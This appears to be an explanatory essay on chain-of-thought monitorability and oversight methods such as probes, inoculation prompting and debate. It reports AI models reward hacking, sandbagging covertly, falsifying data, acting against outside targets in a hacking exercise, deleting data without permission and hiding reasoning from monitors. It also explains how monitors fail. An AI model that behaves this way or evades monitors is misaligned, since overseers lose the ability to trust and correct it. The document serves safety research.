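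Kaufmann and colleagues tested their predictions on the coin-flip task and on a coding task in which the monitor looked for reasoning about backdoors. Monitorability fell sharply when the rewards conflicted and stayed high otherwise. Models found conflicting rewards much harder to optimise, which may be why some earlier studies found no harm.

The framework lets a developer assess a reward before training on it, but only if the developer knows what the output reward actually encourages. A reward for sound-looking steps is aligned if the only way to score well is to solve the problem. If the task has an unnoticed loophole, and exploiting it earns more reward than solving the problem, the same reward could be in conflict. Catching such loopholes is a main reason to monitor the reasoning, so the framework is least dependable in the cases where developers most need it.

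Other researchers apply rewards to the reasoning to make it easier to monitor. In *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), models earn reward from a check on the result and from a reasoning monitor that stays fixed during training. Three different monitors then evaluate the trained models. This is a sensible precaution because a model might learn to satisfy one monitor without becoming easier for others to read.

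Process supervision is the most important possible exception to the practice. Korbak and colleagues think it could make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. They say a developer might reasonably accept a small drop in monitorability if process supervision greatly improved a model's alignment. They also warn that an unconditional promise to protect the chain of thought in its present form could rule out better safety methods. The paper gives their own views, not their employers', but several of them, including Baker, helped develop the case against grading the reasoning.

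In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk about the position paper, one of the paper's lead authors said that most policies in this area involve complex trade-offs. The speaker named two steps without a significant downside: measuring monitorability and using the measurements in decisions about training and deployment. The speaker did not include a ban on grading the reasoning.

### Pressure from the output reward

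A grader that sees only the output can still affect how a model reasons. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so a habit trained into one can spread to the other. A model that learns never to sound suspicious in its answers may start to sound less suspicious in its reasoning too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood believes this has happened at Anthropic. He guesses that Claude models put significantly less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, largely because Claude models don't separate thinking from answering very sharply. He doesn't think the accidental grading was the main cause.

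Developers sometimes train new models on text from older ones, so a new model may also copy reasoning that is hard to monitor. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) studied this and other influences using two indirect measures: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture raised the first, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could raise the second. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't address most of these causes.

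Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that a flawed output reward can be enough by itself. They trained three open models on three tasks and never scored the reasoning:

- The model has to answer within a word limit, but earns reward for exceeding it.
- The model has to compare two answers that people liked equally, but earns reward for favouring the one from Gemini over the one from Claude.
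- The model has to write correct code, but earns reward only if the code passes some tests and fails others.

A control version of each model received the correct reward. After training, models with the flawed reward did the wrong thing at least 93% of the time on the first two tasks and at least 59% of the time on coding. A monitor that read the task and the reasoning, but not the output, flagged only 18% of these cases on average. It averaged 0.17, worse than a coin flip, on a version of g-mean² that measures how well the monitor can tell which reward a model was trained on. In the word-limit task, some outputs were three times too long, although the reasoning was mostly about keeping to the limit.

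The tests exaggerate the problem in some ways. The rewards directly contradict the instructions, whereas exploiting a typical flaw in a real environment earns reward only occasionally. Writing too much takes no careful reasoning, so the argument that a model needs its chain of thought never applied to that task, and a simple word counter would catch the behavior. The coding results also varied widely between training runs. Still, the experiments undermine the assumption that a model will describe its reward hacking as long as nobody grades its chain of thought. Kaufmann and colleagues assume that reasoning is transparent before training puts pressure on it, and they limit their claims mainly to tasks the model can't do without the chain of thought.

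Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy that doesn't require grading the reasoning or knowing in advance what is wrong with the reward. They collected high- and low-reward attempts from different points in training and asked a language model to infer what behavior the reward favored. They tested its descriptions in the prompt of an untrained model and kept the one that raised that model's reward. They then trained with this description added to the prompt. The trained models became much more likely to state the flawed goal in their reasoning, and monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

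## The release of models with less monitorable reasoning

Hiding the chain of thought from graders removes one pressure on it, but a model's reasoning can still become less useful to a monitor. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, and reported that Astra's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than those of earlier models. It justified the release with tests suggesting that Astra misbehaved less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have reported similar but milder problems with their newest models.

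### How OpenAI measured the drop

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. OpenAI measured this with tests it had introduced nine months earlier in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In each test, Astra does a task, and a second model, the monitor, reads a record of the attempt and answers a question about it. For example, researchers might add a hint to a problem, establish that the hint changed Astra's answers, and ask the monitor whether the hint had any influence. In other tests, the monitor has to work out which steps Astra took or whether Astra cheated.

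OpenAI varied what the monitor could read and scored the results with g-mean², which rewards a monitor for flagging bad cases and for not flagging harmless ones.

| What the monitor reads | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | lower at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrows as the reasoning gets longer |
| Actions and final output only | higher |
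| Everything | lower at most lengths |

The last row matters most in practice, because OpenAI's monitor for released models reads everything. Not all of the improvement in the middle row is encouraging. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid the leak less skilfully.

Most of the drop came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, were more often empty or nearly empty, and tended to leave out the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of equal length, several of the gaps largely closed. But users choose a model's effort level, not the length of its reasoning, and at the same medium setting Astra scored lower on almost every test.

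Length doesn't explain everything. In a test with health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave grounds that sounded independent of the opinion. This persisted in longer reasoning. (Astra's final answers to these questions did acknowledge the influence more often than its predecessor's.)

### Solving more without writing

OpenAI also found that Astra, when prevented from writing out a chain of thought, could complete a far wider range of tasks than earlier models, including some that required an immediate numerical answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tested this with competition maths. According to the system card, it estimated that Astra could solve half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes without written reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had limited time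 for testing and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

OpenAI doesn't plan to offer a setting that turns reasoning off. A model's ability to solve problems without writing out its working still matters when reasoning is on, because the model can leave that working out of its written reasoning.

Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models problems with an instruction about how to write the chain of thought, such as alternating capital and lower-case letters. Among chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a desk and then answered correctly.

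Before Astra, OpenAI had judged that this kind of control was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring yet. It had found that control decreased with more training after the initial text-prediction stage. In Astra, control increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why.

OpenAI also instructed Astra to evade monitors, and it succeeded more often than its predecessor. Monitors that could see its actions caught nearly all sabotage attempts in OpenAI's main test. They did much worse when Astra deliberately underperformed, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model doing this covertly. But a monitor with the full record always noticed when Astra was secretly solving a maths problem that it needs to work through in writing. OpenAI therefore thinks the risk may be largely confined to misbehaviour that takes little reasoning. That category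 grows as Astra becomes able to do more tasks without writing.

### OpenAI's reasons for releasing Astra

OpenAI wrote that its alignment tests "make us confident in still deploying this model". The company's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the "primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer of protection. In other words, OpenAI accepted that it would see less of Astra's reasoning because it expected Astra to misbehave less often.

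The most relevant evidence is a simulation in which both models continued 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a fall of 53%. The monitor might flag Astra less often because Astra reveals less, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole fall. The monitor would have to miss more than half of the misbehaviour it would have caught in the older model, and actions such as deleting files are easy to see.

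The outside tests in the system card are less reassuring. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in only 0.17% of runs on a simulated research task, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest effort setting, Astra wrote that it thought it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour wasn't substantial evidence either way. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in a simulated hacking exercise whose rules didn't mention the internet, and Astra took malicious action against outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts. When the rules more clearly prohibited internet access, it did so in 2 of 500.

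The case for release is therefore somewhat circular. Less monitorable reasoning is tolerable if the model is well aligned, but researchers use the reasoning to judge whether good behaviour in a test is genuine. OpenAI seems aware of the problem, since its overview says the findings show the need for ways to audit alignment without relying on the chain of thought.

OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring system to nearly all outside use of Astra in which the model can use tools. The system reads the chain of thought alongside the model's actions, and can pause or end a conversation when it detects a serious problem. OpenAI acknowledges several gaps:

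- Monitoring runs alongside the model's work, so harm can occur before it steps in.
- It cannot link some requests from software developers into one continuous record, or pause them automatically.
- It doesn't cover one older programming interface, in which Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time.

This is the strongest level of evidence that OpenAI has adopted chain-of-thought monitoring. The company kept and expanded the technique while the reasoning it monitors became less informative.

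In its discussion of monitorability, OpenAI doesn't estimate how much capability or money it would have lost by making Astra as monitorable as its predecessor. It also doesn't describe the drop in monitorability as a deliberate trade-off. Whether there was a trade-off depends on what caused the drop.

### Reports of a looped design

Days before the release, The Information reported that part of Astra used a looped transformer, also called recurrent depth. Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, presented the design as fact in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited its use of the architecture to keep the model's reasoning legible. Their reply sounds like partial confirmation, but Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design.

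An ordinary transformer uses each of its layers once for each token it writes, so it has to do long calculations partly in text. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times for each token. It can therefore complete more steps internally, and it passes the intermediate results between loops as lists of numbers that people can't read.

Kahn reports studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. If those savings held for a flagship model, a developer that refused to use loops would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance. In Leike's terms, that would be a performance tax of 100% to 900%, far above the 10% that he thought might already be prohibitive. But these are research results, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computing power the reported loops saved in Astra.

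It isn't clear that loops caused the drop. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and fairly confident that there was no significant direct grading of the chain of thought. The claim about architecture doesn't cover Astra's shorter reasoning or its ability to work without writing, although OpenAI found that this ability rose together with control. Redwood Research also calls the cause unclear, but considers the public evidence consistent with a significant contribution from architecture.

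Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model. OpenAI says it used the same types of data and training for both models, but GPT-6 Sol followed instructions about its chain of thought 23.2% of the time, compared with 60.9% for Astra in the same test. The general training recipe therefore probably doesn't explain Astra's result by itself. The difference could come from size, architecture, or details of training that "same types" doesn't cover.

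### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations a model can perform without passing through readable text. Writing a token resets the count, so a standard model that reasons for thousands of words has the same opaque depth as one pass through its layers. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed the measure, and Redwood Research has worked out a detailed version.

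For a standard transformer, Redwood's approximation is

depth = layers × (4 × log₂ of the model's width + log₂ of the text length + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. For a looped transformer, every repeat of a layer counts again.

Two hypothetical models each have 60 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and a text length of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷), so each layer adds 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 to the depth. The standard model runs each layer once, while the looped model runs its first 10 layers once, the next 40 four times, and the last 10 once. Suppose a problem needs 540 sequential layer steps.

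| | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer steps before writing a token | 60 | 10 + 4 × 40 + 10 = 180 |
| Opaque serial depth | 60 × 86 = 5,160 | 180 × 86 = 15,480 |
| Passes needed for 540 steps | 9 | 3 |
| Tokens written between passes | 8 | 2 |

The standard model has to put its intermediate steps into at least eight tokens that a monitor can read, while the looped model needs only two. Real models don't divide problems this neatly, and two tokens could in principle reveal more than eight, but the looped model needs to write much less.

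Knowing only that a model is looped reveals little about the risk. A model that runs 30 layers twice has the same opaque depth as a standard 60-layer model, so Pachocki's claim that OpenAI limited its use of loops could be true, and the limit could be enough to contain the risk. To check, outsiders would need to know Astra's depth or enough about its design to calculate it.

Developers can calculate this measure before training begins, when they can still easily choose another design. However, Redwood found that one DeepSeek model scored high because of long chains of very small calculations, and considered this a fault in the measure's definition. The measure also does not account for training choices that can make written reasoning easier or harder to follow.

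Google DeepMind's audit of DiffusionGemma shows how much a model's measured opaque serial depth can depend on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma drafts a block of text and revises it over many steps, instead of writing one token after another. Its opaque serial depth initially appeared to be 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. But the researchers found that they could pass the information between steps through readable tokens without losing performance, and counting those tokens as readable reduced the ratio to 1.1. In tests, DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as Gemma 4, although it was still harder to follow how it arrived at an answer, because any word in the draft can change at every step. An unusual architecture therefore doesn't have to make a model less monitorable, and developers can test whether it does.

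### Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Mythos

Google DeepMind has described Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September, as "more challenging" to monitor than its past models. According to Davies and Bearman, the company also said that Argon's chain of thought was still legible and informative and showed no spontaneous obfuscation. When Google compared chains of thought of equal length, Argon had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

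Anthropic has also raised concerns about declining monitorability, particularly in its most powerful Mythos-class models. It reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its chain of thought than Claude Mythos Preview, at least with the prompt that worked best. Anthropic's regular audits keep finding reasoning that doesn't match what the model did, but less of it in more powerful models.

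Of the three companies, OpenAI has reported the sharpest decline, but that isn't enough to rank their models. Each company chose its own tests and definitions, and Davies and Bearman found no standard test for comparing them. OpenAI may have the least monitorable model, or it may have tested its model hardest. All three companies reported a decline despite using different architectures and training methods, so the trend probably isn't due to one design choice at OpenAI.

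### Whether disclosure is enough

The invented numbers below show how the coordination problem that Davies and Bearman describe could work for two developers. Both are safer if both keep reasoning readable, but a developer that does so alone loses customers.

| | Rival keeps reasoning readable | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps reasoning readable | 2 | −2 |
| Developer doesn't | 1 | 0 |

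Both developers do best if both keep their models' reasoning readable. But if one developer thinks the other will do so with probability q, its expected payoff is 4q − 2 if it keeps its own models' reasoning readable and q if it doesn't. It should keep the reasoning readable only if q is above two-thirds.

Disclosure could raise q by letting each company see what the other is doing. It could also damage the reputation of a company whose models become harder to monitor. If that damage lowers the company's payoff by p, the developer will keep its models' reasoning readable when q > (2 − p)/3. With p = 1, any chance above one in three that the rival will cooperate is enough. With p above 2, the developer keeps the reasoning readable whatever the rival does, so disclosure works without an agreement.

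OpenAI received a lot of criticism for Astra. Gizmodo found the system card "not reassuring" about monitoring. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report about loops was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the reported design "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had relied on the agents' chains of thought to reconstruct the July attack on Hugging Face. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, since other companies might copy the technique and take it further.

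OpenAI released Astra anyway, and Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. I think Astra is a weaker test of this than it seems. OpenAI published its measurements on the day of the release, so only the criticism it expected could have affected its decision. Public reaction to the measurements may still influence the next model. A single release also can't show how much further monitorability would have fallen if OpenAI had never had to report it.

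Astra is stronger evidence against the idea that disclosure reassures competitors. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now know that OpenAI was willing to release a flagship model after a large drop in monitorability, which gives them reason to lower their estimate of q. Disclosure builds trust only when the results are good. It could also hurt the reputation of the company that reports most openly, while a rival that tests and publishes less avoids the damage.

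Common reporting rules would reduce that risk. Davies and Bearman propose five disclosures: outside access to raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture, how readable the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour gets past monitors, and how much reading the reasoning improves detection. They audited the three companies' reporting up to mid-October 2026 and found that none reports all five, though each of the five has been reported by at least one company.

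Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, asks companies to report the opaque serial depth of powerful internal models as well as released ones. Outside evaluators would check the reports. They might not need to see the architecture, because interviews with employees and a whistleblower channel could be enough. Outsiders would get the information earlier and could object while a company was still developing a design.

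Redwood also wants each company to publish how it will weigh performance against monitorability. In a 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider monitorability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. As TNW (2026) pointed out, two of the paper's co-authors, Pachocki and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, now publicly disagreed over Astra. OpenAI could say that it had followed the advice, since it measured the drop in monitorability, published it and decided that better alignment outweighed it. The advice didn't specify how large a drop should stop a release.

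OpenAI now says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The system card doesn't give the limit, though OpenAI promised to share more about its approach. Until the company publishes a figure and the test behind it, competitors can't rely on the commitment, and outsiders can't tell whether a future model has exceeded the limit.

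## Oversight methods with little or no accuracy cost

If oversight techniques stay out of production because they reduce accuracy, developers should more often adopt those that reduce it little or not at all. Two of the four techniques compared here fit that prediction: Google DeepMind uses activation probes on Gemini, and Anthropic uses inoculation prompting when it trains Claude. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had begun to bring CriticGPT, a model that finds bugs in code, into its training pipeline, but it is unclear whether OpenAI finished doing so. Process supervision doesn't fit, because it raised accuracy in OpenAI's own maths experiments, yet developers still came to train reasoning models mainly with rewards for results. Four cases are too few to measure how much accuracy matters, and companies are more likely to publicise the methods they kept.

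### Activation probes on Gemini

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest kind works like this:

1. Gemini reads the prompt as usual and produces a list of numbers for each token at a layer in the middle of the network.
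2. The probe multiplies each list by learned weights, which gives every token a score.
3. The probe averages the scores and flags the prompt if the average is above a threshold.

The probe doesn't alter Gemini's weights, so Gemini's answers to the requests the probe lets through are exactly as good as before. The probe also adds very little to the cost of serving Gemini, because it uses activations that Gemini has already computed. Having a comparably capable model check every conversation could double that cost.

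Averaging fails on long prompts. Suppose that 20 tokens of an attack score 6 each and every harmless token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 0.4, above a threshold of zero. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens it is −0.86, and the attack gets through. Taking the highest single score would catch the attack at any length, but one stray harmless token with a score of 6 would then set off a false alarm. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes averages over windows of 10 tokens and uses the highest of them. The attack still scores 6, while the stray token and nine harmless neighbours average −0.3. (The real probe also learns how much weight to give each token.)

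The table compares this probe with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read and classified the prompts. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
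| Missed attacks, long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks, spread over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Missed attacks, disguised in a story | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

False alarms are the closest thing here to an accuracy cost. Given a million ordinary prompts and 100 attacks, the selected probe would flag about 7,000 of the ordinary prompts and 91 of the attacks, so only about 1.3% of its flags would be correct. Kramár and colleagues therefore weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when setting the threshold. They also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Passing about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

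Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini. This is a developer's own statement about a released model, the strongest of the four levels of evidence. But the probes in the study read what users type, so they help Google oversee its users more than they help it oversee Gemini, much like Anthropic's summarising monitor. The researchers also found that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

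The probes were not easy to deploy, even though they avoided a loss of accuracy. Shah and Farquhar call them "quite a complex change in production" because they touch many parts of Google's infrastructure. They credit the company's Frontier Safety Framework with getting it to start on such mitigations well before it needed them. Kramár and colleagues found that using long prompts as training data made training 22 times as expensive, but they got similar results from short prompts by changing the probe's design.

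### Inoculation prompting at Anthropic

Inoculation prompting changes a model's training instructions to request the bad behaviour the developer wants to avoid. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025) gives the example of training data in which some of the code is hard-coded to pass its tests. The developer adds a line such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests" to each training prompt, trains on the data, and leaves the line out when people use the model. The model then tends to write proper solutions.

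This works because training changes a network most where the training example is least expected. As an invented example, suppose the model gives a cheating solution a 5% probability under an ordinary prompt. The surprise, measured as −log of that probability, is 3.0, and training pushes hard towards cheating. If the added line raises the probability to 80%, the surprise is only 0.2. The model would already cheat because the prompt told it to, so training does little to make it cheat without being told. It can still learn whatever else the example teaches about writing code.

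Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation reduced the undesired behaviour in four settings without a substantial loss of the desired capability. Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally worked better as inoculation, so developers can compare prompts without training a model on each one, although the relationship was noisy. They also reported that the developer has to know in advance which behaviour to name, that the trained model sometimes became more willing to comply with harmful requests, and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

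Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 confirms that the company uses the technique. Since training Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, it has used inoculation prompting on "a significant subset of our coding environments", including those most susceptible to reward hacking. Anthropic's reason is that it can't fully prevent reward hacking during training, so it wants to stop the hacking it misses from teaching the model worse habits elsewhere. (The same card says that Anthropic has continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought, a more direct statement of that policy than its disclosures about accidents.)

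Wichers and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates fixed examples, whereas Anthropic changes the prompts in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a prompt that permits hacking could also make the model hack more often during training, and experiments with fixed examples can't test for this. Some evidence does come from reinforcement learning. Wichers and colleagues cite work by Azarbal and colleagues (2025) in which inoculation prompting reduced reward hacking, and in the system card, Anthropic cites its own research, which found the technique effective at keeping learned reward hacking from leading to other bad behaviour. The card's results don't show how well the technique works in production. Opus 4.5 hacked in 55% of attempts at deliberately impossible coding tasks, compared with 80% for Opus 4.1, but both models came after Anthropic had started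 using inoculation, so the difference can't isolate its effect.

One of Anthropic's inoculation prompts encourages the model to maximise its score on objective grading criteria. Anthropic found that this prompt often activated a pattern in the network that the company had labelled "AI goal-directed behavior and instrumental convergence". (Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals can call for the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources.) The implications are unclear, but asking for bad behaviour, even in a limited setting, may have side effects that a capability test won't detect.

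*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives a more concrete reason for caution. Earlier work had found that training a model on insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, and that adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts reduces this on standard tests. When the researchers repeated the training with GPT-4.1, the model still misbehaved under some other prompts, including harmless ones. Anthropic's prompts are different and probably milder, so the result may not carry over to Claude. But it shows that standard tests can miss a technique's side effects if they don't include the prompts that trigger them.

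### CriticGPT and human labelling

In June 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that critiques ChatGPT's code for the human trainers who rate it. To train it, OpenAI had people insert bugs into ChatGPT's code and write feedback as if they had just found them. The same people then compared several critiques of the altered code, which was easy because they knew where the bugs were. OpenAI reported that people who reviewed code with CriticGPT did better than people without help 60% of the time.

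The critic helps the human rater and doesn't constrain how ChatGPT writes, so it has no obvious way to reduce ChatGPT's accuracy and should improve it if the ratings get better. However, CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, and OpenAI found that these could lead trainers to make mistakes. Google DeepMind later found a similar problem in fact-checking. Shah and Farquhar report that AI-generated evidence helped human raters a lot, but that also showing them the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust the AI too much and lower their overall accuracy.

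OpenAI built CriticGPT because ChatGPT's errors were becoming too subtle for its trainers to notice. The company said it was beginning to integrate similar models into its labelling pipeline. This statement is better evidence of adoption than a research result alone, but weaker than one naming a model OpenAI trained with the critic's help. There is no clear public record that OpenAI completed the integration.

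### Process supervision for mathematics

Process supervision gives feedback on each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI hired people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to maths problems. They used the labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. They scored a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities. A solution whose three steps score 0.98, 0.97 and 0.20 gets 0.19, while one whose three steps each score 0.95 gets 0.86.

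For each of 500 test problems, they had a language model write 1,860 solutions and picked one of them in three ways.

| Way of choosing the solution | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% |
| Outcome reward model (judges the solution by its final result) | 72.4% |
| Most common answer | 69.6% |

By the definition used so far, the accuracy cost of process supervision was 72.4 − 78.2 = −5.8 percentage points, meaning that accuracy rose. OpenAI called this a negative alignment tax and hoped it would encourage adoption, but didn't know whether the result would hold outside maths. The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the gap may not be due entirely to the type of supervision, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that removed this difference.

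The labels were expensive because each solution needed nearly eleven on average, whereas a program can check a final answer against the key for almost nothing. The reward model also only chose between finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately put off using reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the solutions, the stage that turned out to matter most for reasoning models.

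### Why reasoning models went another way

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively, and that o1 improved with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI did not say whether it rewarded individual reasoning steps. The view that outcome-based training became central therefore relies mostly on more detailed accounts from other developers, such as DeepSeek.

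DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts when it released R1. Guo and colleagues gave several reasons:

- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Models didn't judge this reliably enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- Once a model supplies the reward, the model in training learns to exploit it. Retraining the reward model to keep up takes more computation and complicates the pipeline.

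DeepSeek agreed with OpenAI that a process reward model is good at choosing between finished answers, but found the advantage too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible because OpenAI's experiment did not train the model that wrote the solutions on the reward model's scores, so it could not learn what the reward model would wrongly accept. In reinforcement learning, the model can learn this with every update.

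Process supervision also takes more computation. DeepSeek's algorithm sampled 16 answers to each question. If each answer had 50 steps, a process reward model would have to make 800 judgements, while checking the answers against a key would take 16 simple comparisons. When computation is limited, this also reduces accuracy, because the developer could have used the extra computation for more training. OpenAI's 2023 experiment found a negative tax by comparing two ways of choosing from the same set of solutions, so it didn't measure this effect. Process supervision therefore probably did reduce accuracy in the setting that mattered, which makes it weaker evidence against the importance of accuracy than it first seems.

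Process supervision of the chain of thought also conflicts with another oversight technique, chain-of-thought monitoring. When OpenAI launched o1, it said it didn't want to train the chain of thought on policy compliance or user preferences, so that it could monitor what the model was thinking. Its 2026 guideline that automated graders shouldn't see the reasoning rules out an automated process reward on that text. A company that followed the guideline would have an oversight reason to avoid process supervision of the chain of thought even if it didn't reduce accuracy. The company could still grade the steps of a written solution.

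### Google DeepMind's turn towards production

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team has changed which techniques it works on. Shah and Farquhar write that the team used to favour conceptual approaches that might scale to systems far more capable than people, and avoided Gemini's current safety priorities, which took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. In July 2026 they described the field as "fully in the midgame".

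They give three arguments for the team's new emphasis on production. First, current models may be similar enough to the future systems that will speed up AI research for alignment methods to carry over. Second, choices made now, such as those that affect how readable the chain of thought is, may persist in later models. Third, if progress is very fast, near-future versions of Gemini could do AI research themselves, so the team would need to have aligned those particular models. One new group, Deep Alignment, looks for projects likely to work on later systems and then develops those projects with the Gemini teams.

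The team's interpretability researchers made a similar change for a different reason. They had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into components that people may be able to interpret. The method gave mostly negative results on practical tasks, so they moved most of their effort elsewhere, including to the probes. Its effect on Gemini's accuracy doesn't seem to have influenced the decision.

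### How Rohin Shah chooses techniques

The career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours published an interview with Shah in 2026. Speaking for himself, he said that Google has to produce a single set of Gemini weights that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, from following instructions to running quickly. He said a change that improves safety can unexpectedly make something unrelated worse. Many changes would make Gemini safer, he said, but the company can make only a few at a time.

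A method that loses no accuracy on a paper's maths test could still make Gemini worse at Thai or slow down its answers, so someone at Google has to check for such effects. Filters outside the model avoid most of these problems, and Shah said they are much easier to update. He also put monitors, evaluations and additional training data among the easier things to adopt, although a new dataset can fail because it harms some other ability.

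Shah advised that outside researchers who want companies to use their methods should measure how much computation, delay for users and organisational complexity those methods add, as well as whether they work. He thinks adding many steps between the model's response and the user is probably out of the question. A method that combines the model's internals with the software around it involves several teams, so it is harder to introduce than a monitor that only alerts someone. He also told researchers to try the simplest method properly before inventing a better one, and said his own team increasingly needs people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it".

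Inoculation prompting does well by these standards because a developer only has to edit training prompts. Process supervision requires step labels and a second model to maintain, so it does badly. The probes also meet the standards less well than inoculation prompting, since they read the model's internals and needed changes across Google's systems, but they addressed a problem that Google had come to regard as urgent. Shah said that for some time the company hadn't tried to stop jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) because it didn't think its models could do serious harm if misused. Once the models might do such harm, Google wanted defences and was willing to use outside research on them.

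He also guessed that at current capability levels MONA would improve a model's overall abilities but need far more human input. His paper hadn't tested this. If he is right, the extra labour is a bigger obstacle to using MONA than lost performance.

### Debate

Debate is the team's main current approach to overseeing stronger models. In a basic version, two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, a weaker judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The team hopes that false claims are easier to expose than to defend, which would let the judge pick the right answer even if it could not find that answer alone.

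One known problem is the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into many hard ones and hides a mistake among them. The honest debater may know the conclusion is wrong but be unable to say which part fails. Shah and Farquhar say the team has made progress on this with prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent gives a probability for each part instead of having to find the mistake.

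Suppose a dishonest argument needs 20 independent claims to be true, and the opponent gives each one a 90% chance. The chance that all 20 are true is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the argument no longer looks convincing. To recover, the dishonest debater has to say which probability is unreasonable, but it can't if it has made the argument so obscure that nobody can locate the flaw.

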